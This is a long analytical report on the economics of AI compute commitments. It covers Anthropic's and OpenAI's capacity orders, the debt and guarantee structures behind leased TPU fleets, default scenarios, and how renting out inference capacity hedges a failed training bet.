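But developers have to order chips and power well ahead. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. With an 18-month wait, the developer in the example has already ordered the next three steps and committed $360 billion by the time the first step opens. It has spread out the payments and construction, but it has lost most of the benefit of being able to stop.

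Fast growth makes this worse. A developer that triples its compute every year and orders 12 to 18 months ahead is always committed to three to five times the compute it is running. Anthropic is roughly in this position, with some 15 GW under contract and about 5 GW projected for the end of 2026.

How much of this a developer can undo depends on its contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom, worth about $161 billion, cannot be cancelled unless one side defaults, but that Anthropic can leave most of its SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times adds that Anthropic plans to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips without a fixed dollar commitment. UA.News dates what appears to be the same capacity to 2028–2031, so Anthropic is planning for chips that will train models not yet designed.

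### Amodei's case for caution

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said he was confident about the technology but worried about the economics, because a company could be right about everything except timing and still get into serious trouble. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he said Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of $8 billion to $10 billion, but he did not know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. He called this range the "cone of uncertainty". Because data centres take one or two years to build, Anthropic had to decide then how much compute to have in 2027. He wanted to buy an amount the company could afford even if revenue came in at the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

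In the February interview, he said that if revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would go from $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Even fivefold growth a year would bring revenue to only $250 billion by then.

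A developer with higher margins can survive a larger forecasting error. In Amodei's simplified model of the industry, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute and uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand falls short, the company uses the spare servers for research, but its compute bill stays the same, so it breaks even when revenue is a third below forecast.

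A delay of *t* years divides revenue by *g*^*t*, where *g* is the yearly growth factor. Revenue is a third too low when *g*^*t* = 1.5, so the longest delay the company can absorb without a loss is:

*t* = ln 1.5 / ln *g*

| Expected growth in revenue | Longest delay without a loss | Result if revenue is a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 12 months | Breaks even |
| 3-fold a year | 4.4 months | Loses $50 billion |
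| 10-fold a year | 2.1 months | Loses $85 billion |

The faster a company expects to grow, the less its margins protect it. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, enough to survive the worst case in the table once. But in this model the loss grows with the size of the order, so a company that had ordered ten times as much would lose $850 billion.

Amodei also doubts that the extra compute would be worth the risk. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a developer would need $1 trillion a year of compute if a competitor had it. Amodei conceded that $1 trillion would bring some gain over $300 billion, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. The additional $700 billion a year would buy a lead of four to five months, by Ho and colleagues' estimate of the returns to training compute, if both companies put the same share of their compute into training.

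### OpenAI's case for buying more

OpenAI sees the larger danger in having too little compute, which its April 2026 memo to investors called "short-sightedness on compute". Customers a company cannot serve go to competitors and may stay there. Kim, who published the memo, agreed with it and complained that Claude was often unavailable.

OpenAI has raised its plans accordingly. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares the target that the company gave investors in February with a presentation from July. Planned spending on compute rose by more than 40%, but the forecast of how much cash the company would burn fell to $278 billion. Both can be true only if OpenAI now expects more revenue or lower costs elsewhere.

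The July plan leaves little room for a delay. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* puts revenue at $36 billion in 2026, rising to $350 billion in 2030. The five-year total is $840 billion, slightly less than the $856 billion for compute. If revenue stayed at $36 billion in 2027 and then followed the planned path a year late, it would not reach $350 billion until 2031, and the total through 2030 would fall to $526 billion. Unless OpenAI cut its spending, its cash burn would more than double, to about $590 billion.

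OpenAI can point out that it has been right about demand before. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, but that revenue beat its target (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It could also slow its orders if growth fell short, but only for capacity it had not yet contracted.

### What demand in 2026 has tested

Anthropic's caution soon left it struggling to meet demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* described paying customers running into usage limits and outages in the spring, and when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Steady tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought it to only about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter, so revenue had grown faster than even the forecast Amodei had considered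 too risky to rely on.

Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. If the premium was 50%, for example, it paid about $1.7 billion more than it would have under contracts signed earlier. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, partly because of the expensive compute and partly because of a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

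These costs were real but bearable, which supports Amodei's view that buying too little is the safer mistake. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had $131 billion on hand. However, Anthropic could correct the mistake partly because SpaceX had built more capacity than its own models needed. If every developer had been as cautious as Anthropic, there would have been much less capacity to rent.

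OpenAI was right that compute would be scarce, but its larger fleet did not make it grow faster than Anthropic. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after $4.6 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI expected $36 billion for the full year, less than three times its 2025 revenue. Customers evidently put up with Anthropic's limits and outages to use the models they preferred. OpenAI's argument that more compute brings faster growth may still hold between developers with equally good models, and the gap in revenue might have been larger if Anthropic had been able to serve everyone.

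No leading developer has yet had to pay for a large fleet through a year of weak sales, so Amodei's warning about buying too much remains untested. Anthropic is far more exposed now than when he gave it. The company has commitments of $895 billion, about half of which it expects to incur by the end of 2030. Its five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, according to Tom's Hardware. To cover them, revenue would have to grow by half from its third-quarter pace, which could happen within months if it kept growing by 47% a quarter.

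Anthropic's customer contracts offer only limited support for Amodei's defence that businesses are less fickle than consumers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum over several years. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, compared with the $70 billion of commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027.

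## Who bears the loss if the demand does not come?

If customers do not come, a developer that still has cash must pay for computers it cannot fully use, and its shareholders bear the loss. Other companies lose money only if the developer stops paying or persuades them to accept less. In Anthropic's case, those companies include the outside investors that paid for many of the chips and buildings it uses.

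### How Anthropic leases chips it could not buy

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres, although its revenue was below $9 billion a year. It had no credit rating, and banks would not lend it enough to buy the chips. According to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, Google and Broadcom, which develop the TPU chips together, did not want to keep the hardware on their balance sheets.

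They turned to AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company that exists only to carry out one transaction. Epoch AI describes how it works. Anthropic commits to lease more than 1 GW of TPU systems for five years. Based on that commitment, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo lend the company $34.5 billion. The company buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. The racks are collateral in case the payments stop. Lenders release the money in stages, about $24 billion of it by summer 2027, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment delivered.

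The debt is split into three tranches, whose lenders have different claims. Broadcom backs the two senior tranches, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

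Investors wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest on B, which relies on Anthropic and the racks alone, than on A2, which has Broadcom's guarantee. A2 lenders also get their money back before B lenders do, so Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of the guarantee, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion.

The gap does not give the probability of default either. Suppose A2 were free of risk and the extra interest only made up for expected losses. The 2.75-point gap would then imply a 13% chance of default over five years if B lenders expected to lose everything in a default, or about 25% if they expected to get half their money back. Lenders also want extra interest for uncertainty and for holding debt that is hard to sell, so they probably thought default was less likely than these estimates imply.

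They also had little financial information about Anthropic. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* reports that investors did not get early access to the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its share listing. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, adds that the rating agency KBRA did not receive free cash flow figures and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade. By November, after the accounts came out, junior debt from Anthropic's financings had traded at yields above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*. Interest rates in general had also risen, so only part of the rise in yields reflects doubts about Anthropic.

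### Who pays for the buildings

A separate set of lenders financed the data centres that house the chips. Project companies borrowed $15.2 billion for five sites with 1.43 GW of capacity. They lease the sites to Fluidstack, which operates AI data centres, and Anthropic leases the capacity from Fluidstack. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that already had access to power, is the developer at Lake Mariner in New York. Its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, and Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's support for each building starts only when the lease does, so if construction runs late, lenders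 depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish the work. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the interest rate is high despite Google's backing.

The Decoder, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Google has backed ten such projects totaling 2.4 GW. If every lease defaulted, Google could owe up to $44 billion. It records $815 million on its balance sheet, less than 2% of that maximum.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

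Before defaulting on its rent for Broadcom's chips, Anthropic could borrow the money from Broadcom. It can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. This would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion it owes under its five-year TPU lease. The 9% interest compounds, so Anthropic does not have to pay it in cash during the loan (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes convert at 85% of the market price (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*). At the higher rate, a dollar borrowed for rent would grow to $1.84 of debt after five years, and each dollar of debt would convert into $1.18 worth of shares. Anthropic's other shareholders would therefore bear much of the cost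 of weak demand through dilution.

Anthropic might not be able to use the notes in a serious crisis. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市文件披露* (2026) reports a warning in the prospectus that certain defaults could restrict Anthropic's use of the notes and make a large part of its lease obligations immediately due.

After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If it took over the lease and kept paying the full rent, even the junior lenders might lose nothing. In a sale, the proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom then covers any shortfall on their loans. The next table assumes that the full $34.5 billion is outstanding and excludes unpaid interest and selling costs.

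| Sale price of the racks | Junior lenders recover | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32.8 billion (95% of the debt) | $2.8 billion of $4.5 billion | Nothing | Everything |
| $30 billion (87%) | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| $17.3 billion (50%) | Nothing | $12.8 billion | Everything |
| $8.6 billion (25%) | Nothing | $21.4 billion | Everything |
| Nothing | Nothing | $29 billion | $29 billion of $30 billion |

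The special-purpose company has no other business, so it passes the whole loss on. The junior lenders get nothing unless the racks sell for more than 87% of the debt, which is unlikely for used chips. The senior lenders are almost completely safe as long as Broadcom can pay.

Regular payments reduce the debt, but the racks also lose value. Suppose Anthropic repays a fifth of each tranche every year and the racks, initially worth as much as the debt, lose 30% of their value a year. After two years, it would owe $20.7 billion on racks worth $16.9 billion. A default would then cost Broadcom $1.1 billion and wipe out the remaining $2.7 billion of junior debt. After four years, the racks would be worth more than the debt.

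Real losses could be much larger, because a slump that bankrupted Anthropic would also depress the price of used AI chips. KBRA's Andrew Giudici, quoted by UA.News, considers TPUs harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Google is the obvious buyer, but in such a slump it might have idle chips of its own.

Broadcom, the chip supplier, would keep the money from racks it had already sold but lose far more in future orders. Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 GW of chips that Broadcom expects to sell by the start of 2028, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*. Broadcom has also committed to $128 billion of purchases through 2028, nearly all for Google's TPUs, and would have to find other customers for those chips.

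At the data centres, Fluidstack would lose the income it needs for rent, and Google would have to step in. Lenders who financed finished buildings would probably recover most of their money, within the limits of Google's promise. The developers would still own buildings with scarce power connections, but they would need new tenants if Google chose to make the termination payment.

Anthropic's contracts with cloud providers work differently, since the provider usually pays for the machines. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and, according to Mint, has to pay the difference if it uses less. This protects Amazon if Anthropic needs less compute than expected, but not if Anthropic runs out of money. Mint's *Anthropic IPO* quotes Corey Quinn of Duckbill, which sells software for managing spending. He considers it almost certain that the two companies will renegotiate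 the contract long before it ends. Amazon could then bear part of the loss even if Anthropic never defaults.

### A larger deal on harder terms

In October 2026, Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide $63 billion for another batch of TPUs, due from 2027. About $43.5 billion of this (69%) is senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The other 31% is junior debt, compared with 13% in the $34.5 billion deal, so lenders are taking on more of the risk that Anthropic fails. If Anthropic does fail and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will cover the shortfall, up to about $43 billion.

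*Broadcom Upgraded By DA Davidson After Anthropic IPO Filing*, from Asianet Newsable, relays a Wall Street Journal report that some banks considered withdrawing because the returns seemed too low for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent nearly two months on the negotiations and agreed to higher interest rates. The banks carry much of the risk until they sell the debt to bond investors, which they plan to do in 2027.

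### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend

In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that payments continue until 2045. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

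Not all of this is binding. Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, $213.8 billion depended on contractual conditions or came with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). That leaves about $680 billion, or 76%, close to the 80% in September's draft prospectus. The largest flexible item in that draft was the SpaceX agreements, worth up to $84.5 billion. But the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of planned spending that has no fixed dollar commitment, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

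OpenAI has filed for a listing only confidentially, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors. The figures are spending forecasts, and outsiders do not know how much of that spending OpenAI has committed to by contract. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported in July that the forecast through 2030 had risen from about $600 billion to $750 billion. The forecast in the investor presentation from the same month was already $856 billion.

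The funding for these plans is uncertain. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but is on track to use it up by 2028, according to CNA. In the autumn it wanted at least $30 billion more, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more worried about AI infrastructure spending (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report). Even $20 billion is 7% of the $278 billion it expects to burn by 2030. Its suppliers can also invest less than they announce. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that this became a $30 billion stake.

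### Is the financing sound?

Epoch AI argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Investors lent nearly $50 billion, some without a guarantee, for a plan that Anthropic announced, and Anthropic's revenue has grown severalfold since the announcement. Each payment reduces the debt and adds to a repayment record that should make later loans easier to get.

Amodei made a similar case on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the commitments "don't seem so large" next to the company's cash and revenue, and that Anthropic tries to order too little compute and buy more when it needs it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*.

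A rough stress test supports him for the next few years. If revenue levelled off at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $290 billion by the end of 2030. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised at least $85 billion from its listing and a share sale to suppliers. Together that is about $55 billion more than the commitments it expects to incur by the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that partner fees and marketing took 19 cents of every dollar of revenue in early 2026. At that rate they would use up the whole $55 billion, and Anthropic would still have salaries to pay. A plateau would therefore not cause a default next year, but it would leave the company short of money before 2031, and a fall in revenue would do so sooner.

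Critics worry more about how few companies back Anthropic than about its cash. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told Fortune that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Broadcom's maximum exposure under its two guarantees is about $72 billion. With the $42 billion of notes, it would be $114 billion, almost twice the $58 billion that Broadcom expects from AI chips in 2026. The guarantees will not all peak at the same time. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short period. The $63 billion deal came only months after the $34.5 billion one.

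The same companies also own shares in Anthropic. Seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of its shares at the listing, and *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Google's stake at 13.4%. At the listing price, that stake is worth about $147 billion, more than three times Google's maximum exposure on the data-centre leases. If AI demand collapsed, Google and Broadcom would have to pay on their guarantees just as their Anthropic shares lost value and their AI chip sales fell. A guarantee from a company outside the industry would not have this weakness.

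Supplier guarantees also probably cannot grow as fast as the data centres. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. If Broadcom backed 20 GW on the terms of the $34.5 billion deal, at roughly $29 billion per gigawatt, its maximum exposure could reach about $580 billion, less whatever the developers had already repaid. Lenders will probably have to accept much more of the developers' own risk, as they began to do in October, and charge more for it.

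## How does selling inference capacity hedge a training bet?

Guarantees such as Broadcom's determine who takes a loss but do not reduce it. A company that controls its own machines can reduce its loss if its new model disappoints, by renting the machines to other developers or using them to run other companies' models for customers. It misses the profits it hoped for but recovers part of what it paid for the chips, buildings and power supply.

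### The bet as a calculation

Suppose a provider spends capital *K* on a fleet to train a model. With probability *p* the model succeeds, and everything the fleet then earns is worth *V*. If the model fails, the provider recovers a share *s* of its capital by selling capacity. The expected profit is:

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*sK* − *K*

Building pays on average when this is positive, which means:

*p* > *K*(1 − *s*) / (*V* − *sK*)

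The table uses $450 billion for *K*, the cost of 10 GW worked out earlier, and assumes that success is worth $1,000 billion.

| Share recovered (*s*) | Loss if the model fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450 billion | 45% |
| 0.3 | $315 billion | 36% |
| 0.5 | $225 billion | 29% |
| 0.7 | $135 billion | 20% |
| 0.9 | $45 billion | 8% |

The value of success is a guess, and the hedge matters more when that value is low. If success were worth only $600 billion, a provider with no hedge would need a 75% chance of success to break even, while one that could recover 70% of its capital after a failure would need 47%.

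The formula also measures only the average result. A provider that could not survive a $135 billion loss should not build on a 20% chance, even though the bet breaks even on average.

### What the machines could earn

The share recovered depends mostly on future rents. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that contracts like SpaceX's bring in about $50 billion per GW a year. That is three to four times what other providers charge, so an ordinary rent is at least $12.5 billion. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), an earlier SemiAnalysis report, estimated that an H100 costs $0.30 to $0.40 an hour to run once its owner has paid for it. That is roughly $2 billion a year for a gigawatt of H100s.

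With these figures, a price of $45 billion per GW and a discount rate of 10%, five years of full occupancy would recover the following shares of that price. The owner switches the machines off when rent no longer covers running costs.

| Rent after the model fails | Share recovered | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $12.5 billion per GW a year | 0.88 | 9% |
| Falls 15% a year | 0.64 | 23% |
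| Falls 30% a year | 0.45 | 31% |
| Halves every year | 0.31 | 36% |
| Starts at half, then falls 30% a year | 0.15 | 41% |

The provider loses some money even in the best case, because ordinary rents do not quite repay the capital with 10% interest. To recover 70% or more, the provider needs rents that fall only slowly for several years and customers who can use these particular machines.

### What makes capacity fungible

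Capacity is fungible if its owner can switch it between training and inference, between models and between customers at little cost. Memory matters here because inference uses it differently from training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides inference into two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, and their computing speed limits how fast they can do it. In the second, called decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time. For every token they must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed is the limit.

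Epoch AI's example is Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, whose trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A rack of 72 GB200s can read them all in about 0.9 milliseconds. Each read can serve hundreds of users, which is why serving many people at once is cheap. But each user also has a separate conversation record, which takes up about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt and grows in proportion to prompt length.

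Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak computing speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed. It then estimated that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long coding sessions. A provider that chose its chips for training speed alone may therefore earn much less from agents than it would expect from the chips' FLOP.

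A large training site has more networking than inference customers need. It needs fast links between all its chips, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has about five million network connections. An inference customer needs fast links only within a rack or across a few racks, and has little reason to pay for the rest.

Sources disagree about how much location matters. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*, Microsoft's chief executive argued for building near customers in many countries, partly because European law can prevent a provider from sending data to Texas for processing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied that the largest uses of inference, such as coding agents, take minutes to finish, so a few milliseconds of extra delay don't matter. Both points can be right, because a remote training campus can serve coding agents for most of the world but cannot take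 over work that must stay in Frankfurt.

Nadella's main worry was hardware built around one model. He said a single change in how models work could make a network's whole layout obsolete. He wanted machines that could run several families of models, and software that could replace one job with another. Nvidia's chips have an advantage here because all the major models run on them. A provider with its own chip design has to find or subsidise its own demand.

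The provider also needs permission to run the models that customers want. Anyone can serve an open-weight model, so competition leaves little profit. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost, while OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models. A provider without a licence for a leading closed model can still rent its machines to that model's developer.

Older machines lose value mainly because newer ones do the same work with less power. In a test of AI agents described by Forkast, a rack of Nvidia's GB300s ran about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, which is one chip generation older. Old chips can still work for years. Amazon was renting out Nvidia's V100 in late 2025, eight years after its launch. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that large cloud companies have been removing working V100s, A100s and even some H100s because newer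 chips earn more from the same power and floor space.

Data center buildings become outdated too, because each generation of chips needs more power and cooling per rack. Nadella therefore preferred to add capacity every year instead of buying several gigawatts of one generation.

A five-year lease protects the provider if rents fall, but prevents it from taking the machines back for its next training run. A contract that either side can cancel within 90 days lets the provider take the machines back, but leaves it exposed to falling rents. Neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, rarely have this choice, because their lenders want a customer who has signed for several years.

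Cloud providers may eventually be able to lock in a GPU rent without signing a lease, by selling futures while keeping their machines available at short notice. The exchange operators CME and ICE plan to offer futures on GPU rents, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. The protection would be imperfect because GPU rents have no single market price. In October 2026, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Futures also would not protect a provider against failing to find a tenant for its data centre.

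### The price of flexibility

A provider that keeps its options open gives up some of the gains from designing everything around one model. Suppose specialised hardware would make a successful model worth Δ*V* more, while flexible hardware would recover an additional share Δ*s* of the capital after a failure. If both cost the same, the flexible design is better when:

*p* < Δ*s* × *K* / (Δ*s* × *K* + Δ*V*)

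With *K* at $450 billion, raising the share recovered from 0.3 to 0.7 recovers an extra $180 billion after a failure. If specialisation adds $100 billion to the value of a success, the flexible design is better unless the chance of success is above 64%. If specialisation adds $300 billion, that threshold drops to 38%. Developers who agree on all the costs can therefore sensibly choose different hardware if they disagree about the chance of success.

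Specialised chips can also save money up front, and the owner keeps that saving even if the model fails. In Patel's interview, the interviewers put equipment at about 75% of the total cost of a data centre and Nvidia's margin at 75%. If all the equipment came from Nvidia, Nvidia's profit would make up more than half of that cost. A company that designs its own chips can avoid paying part of that profit, though it has to pay for the design work and for a partner to help make the chips.

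For example, a specialised fleet might cost $300 billion and recover 20% of that after a failure, while a flexible fleet might cost $450 billion and recover 70%. The flexible fleet would have the higher expected profit only if the chance of success were below 41%, but it would lose less after a failure, $135 billion compared with $240 billion.

Flexibility can also mean turning down a very large customer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Microsoft missed about $150 billion of gross profit when OpenAI signed contracts worth more than $420 billion with Oracle. That is $30 billion a year over five years, compared with Microsoft's total gross profit of $194 billion in its 2025 financial year. Nadella said he did not want a cloud business that mainly hosted one company, and OpenAI would have provided almost half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, within a few years.

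The $150 billion is an upper limit on what this flexibility cost, because Microsoft lost some of the work by building too slowly, and Oracle will earn the profit only if OpenAI can pay. But Microsoft also misjudged demand from other customers and later had to rent capacity from neoclouds and pay their margins. In 2026, having too few chips turned out to be a more common problem than having idle ones. Albergotti (2025), in *Today's AI buildout is just a supercharged Cloud 2.0*, had praised Nadella's approach as a way to avoid owning expensive chips that sit idle.

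### Losing to a rival and losing with everyone else

The hedge works best when a rival wins, because the rival then needs more machines to serve its customers and the loser has some to rent. SpaceX was in roughly this position in 2026. Patel reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* that Google agreed to pay SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, about twice the going short-term rate.

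If a rival's model is very successful, the losing provider's machines could even become worth more than it paid for them. Patel calculates that if a model could do a software engineer's job on a single H100, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times its rent in mid-2026. He accepts that millions of these AI engineers would drive down the price of their work, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

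If AI as a whole disappoints, a provider loses its inference customers as well as its hopes for the model. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the company's spending in October, he said that if AI works overall, "plenty of other people want all our compute" (quoted in Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*), but he did not name a buyer if it doesn't.

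The model can include both kinds of failure. Suppose the provider recovers 70% of its capital if it loses to a rival but only 10% in an industry slump. The average share recovered then depends on how likely a failure is to be part of a slump.

| Share of failures that come with a slump | Average share recovered | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 20% |
| A quarter | 0.55 | 27% |
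| Half | 0.40 | 33% |
| All | 0.10 | 42% |

If half of all failures came with a slump, the hedge would still lower the required chance of success from 45% to 33%. But if the bet failed during a slump, the hedge would only reduce the loss from $450 billion to $405 billion. A company that wants to avoid bankruptcy should plan for that loss rather than the average loss.

An industry-wide disappointment could also be milder, with larger training runs no longer producing better models but customers still using the existing ones. Developers would then have reason to move their research chips to inference, all at about the same time. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its inference capacity without buying any chips. The added supply could make rents fall sharply even while customers kept using AI.

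A very large seller could depress rents by itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. On that basis, the 3.7 million GB200s in the 10 GW example would have equaled more than half of the world's total. If the total tripled every year, they would still be 6% to 9% of it two years later. Unlike a provider with 200 MW to spare, one that has to find tenants for 10 GW at once probably can't count on the market price.

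### Demand, supply and rents in 2026

In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while customers' token use was growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand for inference would grow almost threefold a year relative to supply.

When this would produce a shortage is much less certain. Epoch AI estimated demand from programmers by assuming that everyone who uses AI daily uses it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple. This gives between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, typical for coding agents, the Blackwell chips could produce 6 billion a second. At the growth rates above, demand would overtake supply in about five months if the high estimate is right, but only after three years if the low one is.

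Both sides of the comparison have gaps. The high estimate relies on a reported limit of $300 a day on tokens for some Apple engineers, not on their typical spending. The supply figure covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the demand figure leaves out everyone except programmers. Token counts also combine small and large models. If much of the tenfold growth came from small models, that growth would be weak evidence of demand for the large machines that a failed training bet would leave behind.

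Supply also grew faster than the analysis had assumed, at least for agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth in agent capacity at 4.6-fold a year. Demand would still outpace that if it grew tenfold a year, but not if it grew fourfold. Agent capacity probably outgrew ordinary computing capacity because newer chips suit agents better, so an owner of older machines gets none of that improvement and faces more competition.

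Rising rents suggest that demand for chips outpaced supply in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that the rent of an H200 rose 160% between January and October, and that of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 120%. The rent of the older H100 rose 35%, and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive to rent. Every chip in the comparison rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its rent had fallen steadily to zero over six years.

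The H200's large price increase is the most informative, because the chip runs a twentieth as many agents per megawatt as the newest ones. When capacity is short, customers rent whatever is available. In a glut, they could choose the machines that are cheapest to run, and H200 owners would have to cut their prices first.

At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 that is always in use earns about $21,000 a year after running costs. The training systems of 2024 cost $50,000 to $70,000 per H100, including the building, so their owners would recover the whole cost in two and a half to three and a half years at that rent. An owner whose model failed in 2026 could therefore hope to get most of the money back by renting out the chips, if they suited customers and rents held.

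Part of the increase comes from a shortage of parts rather than from customer demand. Memory chips are in short supply, and the research firm TrendForce expects this to last through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The shortage makes new machines more expensive, which raises the value of old ones, but only until it ends. Rents are also volatile. Semafor reported in May that the H100's rent had risen 63% in a month, yet by October it was only 35% higher than in January.

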